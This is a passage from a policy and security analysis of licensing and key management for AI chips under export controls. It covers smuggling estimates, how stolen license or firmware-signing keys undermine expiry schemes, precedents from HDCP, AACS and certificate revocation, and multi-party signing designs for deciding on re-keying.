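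Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, reduced the total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, and scaled up the result by assuming that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. It also estimated sales in China from the number of vendors and the volume each one handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the one-quarter figure is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI's range for it is 10% to 80%.

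One disputed case makes up more than a third of the alleged total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. In a late 2025 audit, NVIDIA couldn't find about 50,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). NVIDIA later said it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000. But Grunewald also relays a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much the two sets of chips overlap.

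The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Newer evidence suggests that the trade has grown. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone. AI servers share a customs code with ordinary servers, but the average price of servers shipped under that code from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost.

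Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, as an H100 does with cooling, that is more than 900,000 chips. The number is lower if many are newer models that draw more power. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure, so outsiders can check only part of it.

A working licensing scheme would make smuggled chips less attractive, but a state that had secretly stolen the license key would still have good reason to buy them.

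### Why expiring licenses don't stop a thief's chips

Petrie describes license expiry as a deadman's switch. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place, so the chip turns itself off unless it keeps receiving new licenses. This works on lost chips, and on smuggled chips whose holders have no source of licenses.

A deadman's switch, which halts a chip when its license expires, doesn't work if the chip's holder can get forged licenses. Suppose the issuer discovers a theft on March 1 and stops signing with the old key. A smuggled chip running on a genuine week-long license halts by March 8. But if the holder of an identical chip loads a forged license on March 7, that chip keeps running. The forged license can name a minimum firmware version that the chip already meets, so the chip can accept it without an update. Notice that the key has been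 revoked never reaches the chip, because of the same isolation that made a deadman's switch necessary.

How many chips escape depends on how widely the thief shares the licenses. A state might keep them for its own data centers, because every outsider with one could expose the theft. A criminal who sold them would accept that risk, and anyone willing to pay could then keep using a chip after its original license expired.

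Expiry can stop a thief only if renewal requires a key that the thief doesn't have. That requirement has to be built into the chip before the theft.

### Keys and firmware with built-in limits

The table compares three ways to do this. Expiring firmware is Aarne and Petrie's proposal, and the other two extend Petrie's 2024 design.

| Design | Clock or counter needed | Honest chips if renewal fails | Thief with the license key | Thief who also has the firmware-signing key |
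|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each key works for one calendar year | A clock the owner can't stop or turn back | Run until the last key on the chip expires | Stopped by the end of the year | Can load firmware without the check |
| Each key works for 52 licenses | A fuse for each license | Halt after the 52nd license | Gets at most 354 days of running time per chip | Can load firmware without the check |
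| Firmware expires after one to three months | A clock the owner can't stop or turn back | Lock, or drop to limited computing | Stopped when the firmware expires | Can sign firmware that never expires |

#### Keys with dates

A chip could leave the factory with five public license keys, one for each year from 2027 to 2031, and reject each key outside its year. Someone who stole the 2027 key could use it only until the end of 2027. This limit would hold even if the issuer never discovered the theft and the chip's owner refused every update. If a theft is equally likely on any day of the year, the thief could use the key for six months on average.

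But the chip needs a reliable date, and its owner controls everything around it. An owner could stop a battery-powered clock by removing the battery. If the chip burned one fuse every month, or 60 over five years, it could reject any date before the last recorded month, but the owner could still freeze the clock at that month. A chip that no longer has a reliable date should therefore not run until it receives a signed message with the current date. The message has to include a fresh random number from the chip. It also has to be signed with a different key from the one used for licenses, because a thief who could sign dates with the license key could keep the chip's date in 2027 forever.

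Honest owners wouldn't notice the change of key each January, because the next key would already be on the chip. The issuer could let the old and new keys overlap for a few weeks to allow for clocks that drift. But a dead battery would stop an air-gapped chip until someone carried its random number out and brought a signed date back. Every chip would also stop working at the end of 2031, even if it was still useful.

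#### A fixed succession of keys

A chip could instead stop accepting key 1 the first time it receives a license signed with key 2. Chips with honest owners would then switch keys without needing a clock, but a thief would never load such a license onto the chip.

A chip that never receives the update can still limit how long a stolen key works by counting licenses. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip already records each license ID and accepts only higher ones. The manufacturer could also make the chip accept key 1 only for IDs 1–52, key 2 only for IDs 53–104, and so on, and cap each license at 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last 6.8 days. Key 1 could then run a chip for at most 52 × 6.8 days, or about 354 days. If a chip had already reached ID 40 when someone stole the key, the thief could issue it only 12 more licenses, enough for 82 days.

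A thief would get the full 354 days from an unused chip, even one that had been in storage for three years. Weekly licenses would also use 260 fuses in five years, more than many chips may have to spare. Petrie points out that writing to this kind of memory can depend on an outside voltage source, which an attacker might disable. The chip should therefore burn the fuse and read it back before it starts computing.

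The later secret keys have to be somewhere the thief hasn't reached. The issuer could keep them in separate vaults, or derive them all from one secret with a hash function *H*. It would choose a random number *s*<sub>5</sub> and compute the others backwards:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)

The signing office would receive *s*<sub>1</sub> and generate the first key from it. After the office had signed its last license with that key, the vault would release *s*<sub>2</sub>. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so a thief with *s*<sub>1</sub> couldn't work out *s*<sub>2</sub>. The vault would have to guard only one secret, *s*<sub>5</sub>, but anyone who stole it could compute all five keys.

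Chips reach their 52nd license at different times, so the issuer would have to use two consecutive keys at once for much of the year. If it couldn't retrieve the next secret from the vault in time, legitimate chips would begin to halt.

#### Expiring firmware

The expiring firmware that Aarne and Petrie propose would also limit the damage from a stolen license key. The old firmware contains the public half of the stolen key. When that firmware expires, the chip needs a new version, which contains the public half of a different license key. A thief with only the stolen license key can't extend the old version, because that requires a firmware signature.

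Honest owners bear more risk under this design. A state could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates, which would shut down everyone else's chips. Allowing extensions signed by only some of the approvers would prevent this. To stop an approver from secretly signing an extension for its own chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

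Expired chips could also fall back to a permanent set of basic rules that always allows small-scale computing. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early designs. They add that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback rules without the users' cooperation.

#### Where the check happens

A thief with the firmware-signing key can defeat all three designs in their simplest form, because firmware does the checking. Permanent boot code could also enforce dates on the firmware-signing keys, which would limit the damage from that theft. Petrie's 2025 security blocks check licenses in the circuit, so new firmware can't remove the check. But the blocks have no clock, so they would have to get the date from the controller, which is untrusted.

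### How much computing a stolen key exposes

A rough measure of the damage is

exposure = *N* × *h* × *L*

where *N* is the number of chips that trust the stolen key, *h* is the share in hostile hands, and *L* is the number of years for which those chips stay useful. The result is in chip-years.

Epoch AI counts 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025, and its median estimate of smuggled chips is 466,000. If all 7 million chips needed licenses signed with one key, smuggled chips would make up 6.7% of them. That percentage is slightly too high, because the smuggling estimate runs two months longer and includes some older models.

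For *L*, the range that Petrie and Aarne cite is 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the next generation. If someone steals the key on the day the next generation launches, and every smuggled chip gets forged licenses, the exposure is:

| Smuggling estimate | Hostile chips | Share of fleet | Exposure over 2.7 years | Exposure over 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 211,000 | 3.0% | 0.6 million chip-years | 0.8 million chip-years |
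| Median | 466,000 | 6.7% | 1.3 million chip-years | 1.8 million chip-years |
| High end | 1,086,000 | 15.5% | 2.9 million chip-years | 4.2 million chip-years |

Uncertainty about smuggling matters much more here than uncertainty about obsolescence. A theft one year before the launch would add a year to *L*. If each license key worked for only one calendar year, *L* would fall to an average of six months, and the median exposure to about 233,000 chip-years.

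Old chips may now lose importance slightly faster than the range of 2.7 to 3.9 years implies. That range corresponds to an estimated doubling time of 10 months for installed computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If installed computing power grows at the same pace, and a generation becomes obsolete after the same number of doublings, the range shrinks to 2.4 to 3.5 years and the median exposure is 1.1 to 1.6 million chip-years.

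At that pace, a hostile stock that starts with 3% of the world's computing power falls to 1.2% after a year and about 0.5% after two, though it can still do as much computing as before. Parshall's estimates imply that about 2,080 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two years. A group with 1% of the smuggled total, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could do it in under eight months. Aarne and Petrie warn that better algorithms could eventually make even runs below a fixed limit dangerous. Chips too old to train the best models can also keep running existing ones until they wear out.

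### What recovery meant for HDCP and AACS

HDCP, a system developed by Intel, encrypts video sent from a player to a screen. In its first version, the licensing company has a secret master key, a symmetric table *S* of 40 × 40 numbers. Each device has a public identifier, a column of 20 ones and 20 zeros, and the company multiplies *S* by this column to produce the device's secret keys. When a player with identifier *a* is connected to a screen with identifier *b*, the player computes *b*<sup>T</sup>(*Sa*) and the screen computes *a*<sup>T</sup>(*Sb*). The two results are equal because *S* is symmetric, and the devices use the shared number to set up encryption.

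In September 2010, someone posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. HDCP could revoke devices by including a list of identifiers in new discs and broadcasts, which players must refuse. This works when one device's keys leak. But anyone with the master key can calculate valid keys for any identifier, including those of genuine televisions, so no list could block impostor devices without also blocking genuine ones.

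Nobody could change the keys in televisions that people already owned. Intel threatened legal action against anyone who used the master key to build copying devices. The technical remedy was a newer version of HDCP with different keys and cryptography. Studios required players to send much of their 4K material only to screens with version 2.2. Some early 4K televisions lacked that version and couldn't show those films. Many devices still use the first version for ordinary high-definition video, 16 years after the leak.

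AACS, which encrypts Blu-ray discs, was better prepared. Each disc contains a block of data that approved players use to work out how to decrypt the film. To revoke a player, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that the player's keys no longer work. In February 2007, a hacker found a key that unlocked the discs released up to then. The licensing body announced in April that it was revoking the affected PC programs, and their users had to install updates to play new discs. The first discs with the new block went on sale in late May, but hackers had broken it about a week earlier. The licensing body could protect future discs by changing the block again, but the old key will always open the discs released before the first change.

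Like an unreachable chip, an early Blu-ray disc can't be made to reject a stolen key. In both systems, recovery meant protecting new films and giving up on old ones. Studios could accept this because a film earns much of its money early. They could also withhold new films, since a television can't show a film that no player will send it. But a chip in an adversary's data center can keep working as long as it has electricity, data and forged licenses.

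### Remedies outside the chip

Some holders of unreachable chips still need other people to supply them with advanced AI models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that up-to-date chips could share these models only with chips that can attest to running recent firmware. This would keep new models off hostile holders' chips unless someone leaked them. It wouldn't stop the holders from training their own models or running ones that anyone can download.

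Owners may also smuggle chips to a secret data center and, when the chips never report, claim they were lost in transit. An issuer estimating its exposure should assume that an adversary controls any missing chips until someone finds them.

For chips that owners already have, Petrie proposes making the firmware update a condition of the warranty and of favorable treatment when they apply to buy more. That should persuade a cloud company that wants next year's model. A smuggler probably has no warranty to lose, but the manufacturer can also refuse to supply parts or repairs. This would take chips out of use slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, 82% would still be working after 3.9 years.

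Export rules can keep more chips from reaching the thief. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues write that NVIDIA has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Such measures would keep the hostile share from growing after a theft, but they can't switch off chips that have already arrived.

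A cooperative government can seize these chips wherever it can enter the building that houses them. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), US authorities have hidden trackers in the packaging of some server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, favors locating chips by how quickly they answer a message from a server in a known place, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A quick answer shows that a chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. CSET expects such a system to produce useful leads but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. A chip running on forged licenses can stay offline and never answer, but the missing answer would give inspectors a reason to visit the last registered owner.

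If the chips are in an adversary's territory, the issuer may only be able to wait for them to become obsolete. If new chips can get a new key without a redesign, the wait is the 2.7 to 3.9 years in the exposure calculation. If the theft reveals a flaw that requires new hardware, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply a wait of 3.7 to 7.9 years, because changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years first. They also warn that the growth in computing power may slow after 2030, when AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If computing power doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, even new chips that needed no redesign would take about five to seven years to make the old ones obsolete.

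## Who decides to revoke a key, and on what evidence

Re-keying is costly and may not reach the thief's own chips, so whoever controls the key has to decide whether a suspected theft justifies re-keying, usually before anyone can prove the theft.

Nobody has publicly faced the decision to revoke a governance key for AI chips. The numbers in the worked case below are invented, and the rules for sharing the decision come mostly from published proposals. The practical evidence comes from companies that must revoke website certificates by a deadline.

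### When a suspicion justifies re-keying

Let *p* be the probability that someone has stolen the key, *H* the harm that re-keying would still prevent if they have, and *C* the cost of re-keying. Re-keying is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*

If the thief would do harm *D* from now on, and re-keying would prevent a share *r* of it, then *H* = *rD*, and re-keying is worthwhile once *p* exceeds *C*/(*rD*). *H* excludes harm the thief has already done or can still do on chips that won't receive the new key.

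Suppose re-keying a million chips costs $50 million, close to the earlier estimate for downtime, failed chips and a four-week overlap. Suppose a government estimates that forged licenses would cause $2 billion in harm over the next 50 weeks.

| Share of harm that re-keying prevents | Preventable harm | Re-key if the probability of theft exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 5% |
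| 10% | $200 million | 25% |
| 2% | $40 million | Never |

In the last row, almost all the thief's chips are unreachable, and re-keying costs more than it saves even if the theft is certain. The issuer would do better to put a new key in new chips and spend the re-keying money on finding the old chips.

The share of harm that revoking a key can prevent depends partly on which key was stolen. If a state uses a stolen license key only on smuggled chips, replacing the key in other chips does little except stop the state from selling forged licenses to their owners. If a firmware-signing key is stolen, the owners at risk want the update, so revocation can prevent a large share of the harm, and even a small suspicion of theft is enough to justify it.

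A short investigation is often worth the delay. In the 25% row, if the probability of theft is 20%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $40 million and re-keying costs $50 million. If a week's investigation could establish whether the key was stolen, the expected cost would fall to about $11 million, because the issuer would re-key only in the one case in five where the theft was real, after another $4 million of harm. But an investigation can be inconclusive, as Microsoft's was, so the issuer should set an end date before starting one.

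How much a piece of evidence should change *p* depends on how much more likely that evidence is after a theft than without one. Suppose the issuer starts with a 1% probability of theft. A rumor that is three times as likely after a theft raises the probability to about 3%. A seized license with a valid signature and no ledger entry might be a thousand times as likely, which raises it to about 91%. With a threshold of 25%, only the license justifies re-keying. With a threshold of 2.5%, the rumor does too, and a hostile state could force a costly key change by starting a rumor. If an adversary would spread the rumor whether or not anyone had stolen the key, the issuer should ignore it.

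The parties also disagree about the values of *H* and *C*. Chip owners pay most of the cost of re-keying, while the harm from a stolen key may fall on a country that owns few chips. An issuer may demand too much proof of a theft because the theft would embarrass it. A government that pays none of the cost may be willing to revoke a key on too little evidence.

### The deadlines for website certificates

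Website certificates have a rule that leaves much less to judgment. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on together, an authority must revoke a certificate:

- within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised the website's secret key, or of learning of a proven method that easily computes it from the public key
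- within five days of learning of a proven method that exposes the key to compromise, or of clear evidence that the method used to generate it was flawed
- within seven days if the compromised key belongs to a subordinate authority, which signs certificates for others.

Losing a subordinate authority's key is far more dangerous than losing a website's, yet the deadline for revoking it is longer. Revoking it is also more disruptive, because it breaks every certificate that depends on the key. Authorities may consider the consequences of revocation and the credibility of the complainant, but only to choose a date before the deadline.

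The time limit for revocation starts when the authority receives evidence of a leak, and for many leaks it never does. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, compared 945,560 leaked secret keys with public certificate logs. In September 2025, 2,622 of the keys still matched a valid certificate. The researchers found only 80 revoked certificates, three of which listed key compromise as the reason. They emailed the owners, and 9% replied. They then asked the authorities to revoke 2,193 certificates. By January 2026, 18.5% of the original group had been revoked, while more had expired.

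Before acting, authorities wanted either the secret key itself or a message signed with it as proof. This requirement works for keys that programmers publish by accident, but an informant reporting a spy's theft couldn't meet it.

Weak checks cause the opposite problem, the revocation of keys that haven't leaked. According to SecurityWeek, the researcher Hanno Böck got the certificate authority Symantec to revoke certificates for his own test sites by falsely claiming that their keys had leaked. Another authority, Comodo, rejected the false claim.

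Someone who has the secret keys can force a revocation by disclosing them. DigiCert (2018) said that a reseller, Trustico, had asked it to revoke customers' certificates but wouldn't give details of the alleged compromise. Trustico's chief executive then emailed DigiCert about 20,000 of the secret keys. Emailing the keys compromised them, so the 24-hour rule required DigiCert to revoke the certificates.

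#### How well authorities meet the deadlines

In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore when checking who controlled certain websites, and had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates. *Delayed revocation of 1910322*, by Rowley and other DigiCert employees (2024), reports that the revocation took five days. Many customers didn't see the warning in time, and some thought the email was a scam. One customer got a court order against revocation about three and a half hours before the deadline.

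When DigiCert asked the team that runs Chrome's certificate program about a delay, the team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. DigiCert tried to limit the delay to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many applied that it couldn't review the claims, and it gave nearly everyone until August 3. One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but cut off services that the Chrome team agreed were critical.

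Other certificate authorities have also missed revocation deadlines. Microsoft PKI Services' *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829* concerns certificates that broke the rules because of a copying error in a policy document. In *Delayed revocation of TLS certificates affected by bug #1993357*, wangjiatai (2025) reports that SHECA, a Chinese authority, missed its deadline on October 13, 2025, and planned to finish revoking the certificates on October 21.

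None of these cases began with a stolen key. The rules also require quick revocation for procedural faults, and some authorities comply. SSL.com revoked certificates in April 2026 although it saw no sign of compromise, according to *2026-04-03 EJBCA Incident and Mass Revocation Event* (2026). These cases show how hard it is to replace many certificates quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how authorities would act if they knew a thief was using a key.

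A revoked key also has to stay revoked. Wilson (2026), who manages Mozilla's certificate program, reviewed 141 incident reports from January and February. Most didn't involve compromised keys, but his list includes at least three certificate authorities that had issued new certificates for keys already reported as compromised.

A license issuer could copy certificate authorities' preparations for mass revocation more easily than their deadlines. Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to declare that they maintain a mass revocation plan, with measurable triggers and a yearly test that does not affect working certificates. The maximum certificate lifetime also fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 47 in March 2029.

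A deadline for the issuer's decision would be more useful than a 24-hour limit on revocation, which would be unrealistic for chips where revocation requires restarts and couriers. The issuer might have three days to publish what it had found and which response it had chosen.

### Responses short of re-keying every chip

An issuer with weak evidence has cheaper options than a full re-keying. The table assumes that someone may have copied a license key.

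| Response | Effect on the thief | Burden on honest owners | Can the issuer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely, with extra reports and inspections | None directly, but forgeries are easier to find | Staff time | Yes |
| Shorten new licenses from a month to a week | None on the thief's chips, but honest chips can change keys sooner | About four times as many deliveries | Yes |
| Require a second signature on each license | Forged licenses fail on chips that have received the instruction | Delays if the second signer is slow | Yes |
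| Re-key one batch | Forged licenses fail on updated chips in that batch | Restarts and some failed chips | No, once chips have revoked the old key |
| Re-key all batches | Forged licenses fail on all updated chips | The same, across the fleet | No, once chips have revoked the old key |

Requiring a second signature is a quick response only if the manufacturer planned for it. Each chip would need a second public key from the start, and a different organization would need to hold the matching secret key. That organization would sign the instruction that makes chips require both signatures, and a signature from the license key alone must not be enough to cancel that instruction. Without this preparation, the issuer would have to send out new firmware, which is most of the work of re-keying.

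The issuer can justify re-keying one batch on much weaker evidence than re-keying the fleet. With 20 equal batches, re-keying one costs about $2.5 million. If the preventable harm is $200 million and all of it comes from that batch's key, the probability of theft needed to justify re-keying falls from 25% to 1.25%. The issuer could identify the right batch from a recovered forgery, because the forged signature verifies under only one of the 20 public keys. But if the thief may have copied all 20 secret keys from one module, the issuer has to consider re-keying the whole fleet.

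The issuer should decide in advance which evidence leads to which response. For example, an unexplained signature in the module's count might trigger the second signature, and a confirmed forgery might trigger re-keying of the batch. Staff would then have less room to explain away embarrassing evidence, and owners could object to the rules before an emergency.

### Sharing the decision among several keyholders

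Petrie and Aarne give a short program for a chip that accepts firmware only if *k* of *n* parties have signed it:

1. The chip computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the attached signatures, skipping any signer who isn't on its list or whom it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature with that signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
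4. It accepts the firmware once the count reaches *k*.

Skipping repeat signers is essential, because otherwise a thief with one key could sign *k* times.

This quorum survives *k* − 1 thefts, but *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can block any update by refusing to sign. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) With seven keyholders, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Stolen keys the quorum survives | Refusals that block an update |
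|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | 1 |

If someone copies a keyholder's key, the keyholder still has the original and can help sign the update that replaces it. But the keyholder might refuse, perhaps because it denies the theft or arranged it. If all seven keyholders must sign, the others can't remove that keyholder without its consent, and accidentally losing a single key would end all updates.

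#### Replacing one key before the thief has enough

An update can change the list of signers, so the group can replace a stolen key before the thief has collected *k* keys. Regular replacement helps even if nobody notices the thefts. Suppose an update needs three of five keys, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year. Over five years, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.76%. Replacing all five keys every year reduces that chance to about 0.04%. The real chance would be higher if the keyholders all used the same model of hardware security module, because one flaw could expose every key.

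Chips that miss the updates keep the old list of keys. A thief who steals one key in 2027, another in 2028 and a third in 2029 could then sign firmware for those chips, even though the group replaced each key in time to protect the updated chips.

Splitting the secret key into shares avoids this. The chip stores one public key, and any *k* shareholders can sign together. In the standard method, the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial *f* of degree *k* − 1, and shareholder *i* holds *f*(*i*). To refresh the shares, the group generates another random polynomial *g* of the same degree, with *g*(0) = 0, and shareholder *i* adds *g*(*i*) to its share. The secret stays the same because *f*(0) + *g*(0) = *f*(0), so the chips don't need an update. A thief can't combine shares stolen before the refresh with shares stolen afterwards to sign.

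The thief can still get the key by stealing *k* shares between two refreshes, or by finding old shares that the holders failed to destroy. The joint signature also usually doesn't show who signed, which makes it harder to hold signers to account.

### Emergency powers and how a keyholder could abuse them

Letting one party replace a key quickly makes the most sense when someone has stolen the firmware-signing key, because a group of governments might argue for weeks while other people's chips were at risk. If re-keying would prevent all of the $2 billion in harm, each week of delay would cost $40 million. The manufacturer knows the chips best and could probably have an update ready before the governments agreed on what to do.

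A party that can put a new key on every chip can also make itself the only keyholder. It could announce a theft that never happened and refuse to show evidence, saying that doing so would expose an intelligence source. Sometimes that would be true, so other states couldn't treat the refusal as proof of bad faith. Anyone who stole the emergency key could also take over the fleet by replacing its keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever sets the rules for such chips can exert great power over their use very cheaply.

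Requiring everyone's consent before revoking a key protects owners and other states from this, but the stolen key keeps working until they all agree. A country with many chips and friendly relations with the manufacturer will probably prefer fast revocation. A country that fears the manufacturer's government would have good reason to accept the delay, even though thieves could use the key for longer.

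Preventing governments from abusing their keys can also make theft easier. Petrie and colleagues consider letting chips run on a license from any one of several governments, so that no single government can shut down a rival's chips. A thief would then need only one government's key. If each of five keys independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.6%. Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring all the governments to sign each license. A thief would then need all five keys, but any government could halt every chip by withholding its signature.

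Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. For example, two of five keyholders might be able to suspend a key for two weeks, while chips relied on a spare the group had generated earlier. If the other keyholders didn't confirm the suspension within that time, the old key would work again. Authorizing a new key or burning a fuse would take four keyholders.

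Someone who faked an emergency could then cause some disruption but couldn't take permanent control, provided the two keyholders couldn't sign with the spare key by themselves. The chip would also need to limit how often anyone could suspend a key. The suspension would take effect only on chips whose owners installed it.

### Vetoes, extensions and double signing

Under the basic arrangement in Aarne and Petrie's report, a few "approvers," probably major states or blocs, must all sign every update, so each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie also consider majority voting, but worry that a majority could act together against one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip used mainly there. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

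If each approver has a veto, the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver allows. After a key theft, a state that benefits from the stolen key could also veto replacing it, and would then remain free of the rules while its rivals' chips still enforced them.

Aarne and Petrie's model of when states break agreements suggests how dangerous that could be. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1. A state gains by breaking it if

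*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* > 1

where *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first wins. If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, breaking the agreement pays only if *w* is above 74%. If *U* is 2, the threshold drops to 56%. The authors expect *w* to be higher when chips enforce the rules, because the other side needs time to free its own chips. A veto over new firmware would give the first state an even longer lead.

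Aarne and Petrie's expiring updates would weaken the veto, because firmware containing a stolen key's public half would eventually stop running unless enough approvers extended it. It is hard to choose how many approvers an extension should need. If one signature is enough, no approver can shut down the fleet by refusing to sign the next version, but a thief with one approver's key can keep old firmware running indefinitely. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to shut down the third's chips. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage to force concessions on safety or on sharing AI's benefits.

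Low thresholds also make secret double signing easier, because an approver that has publicly signed a stricter version needs fewer partners to extend the old one for its own data centers. The signing device that numbers its signatures would prevent this only if the approver had no copy of its key outside the device. Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, which would make secret extensions harder but let a smaller group block extensions by refusing to sign. Their third remedy, attestation of each chip's firmware version, would not cover chips that a state has hidden and reported lost.

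A public log would also help if chips refused extensions that weren't in it. Every approver has to sign the new update, so a later-dated extension of the old version would show that an approver had broken its commitment or lost control of its key.

### A minimum that nobody can revoke

Aarne and Petrie call the permanent fallback rules for expired chips a baseline ruleset and compare them to a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permission. A chip could run anything if it could verify that it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. It could also run programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as an existing AI model with its safeguards in place.

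This would make re-keying less costly, because honest chips that missed the change could still do some of their work. If the fallback halved the cost in the worked case to $25 million, the 25% threshold would fall to 12.5%, and the issuer could act on weaker evidence. States might also accept majority votes more readily if losing a vote didn't shut down their chips completely. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being unable to develop advanced AI indefinitely.

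The same permissions would protect a thief's chips, and the key that approves safe programs would be another governance key worth stealing. Petrie and colleagues already consider irrevocable approvals risky, because a model's dangers may not become apparent until long after its release. If a thief used the key to approve a dangerous model, the chips would keep running it even after the issuer had discovered the theft and replaced the key.
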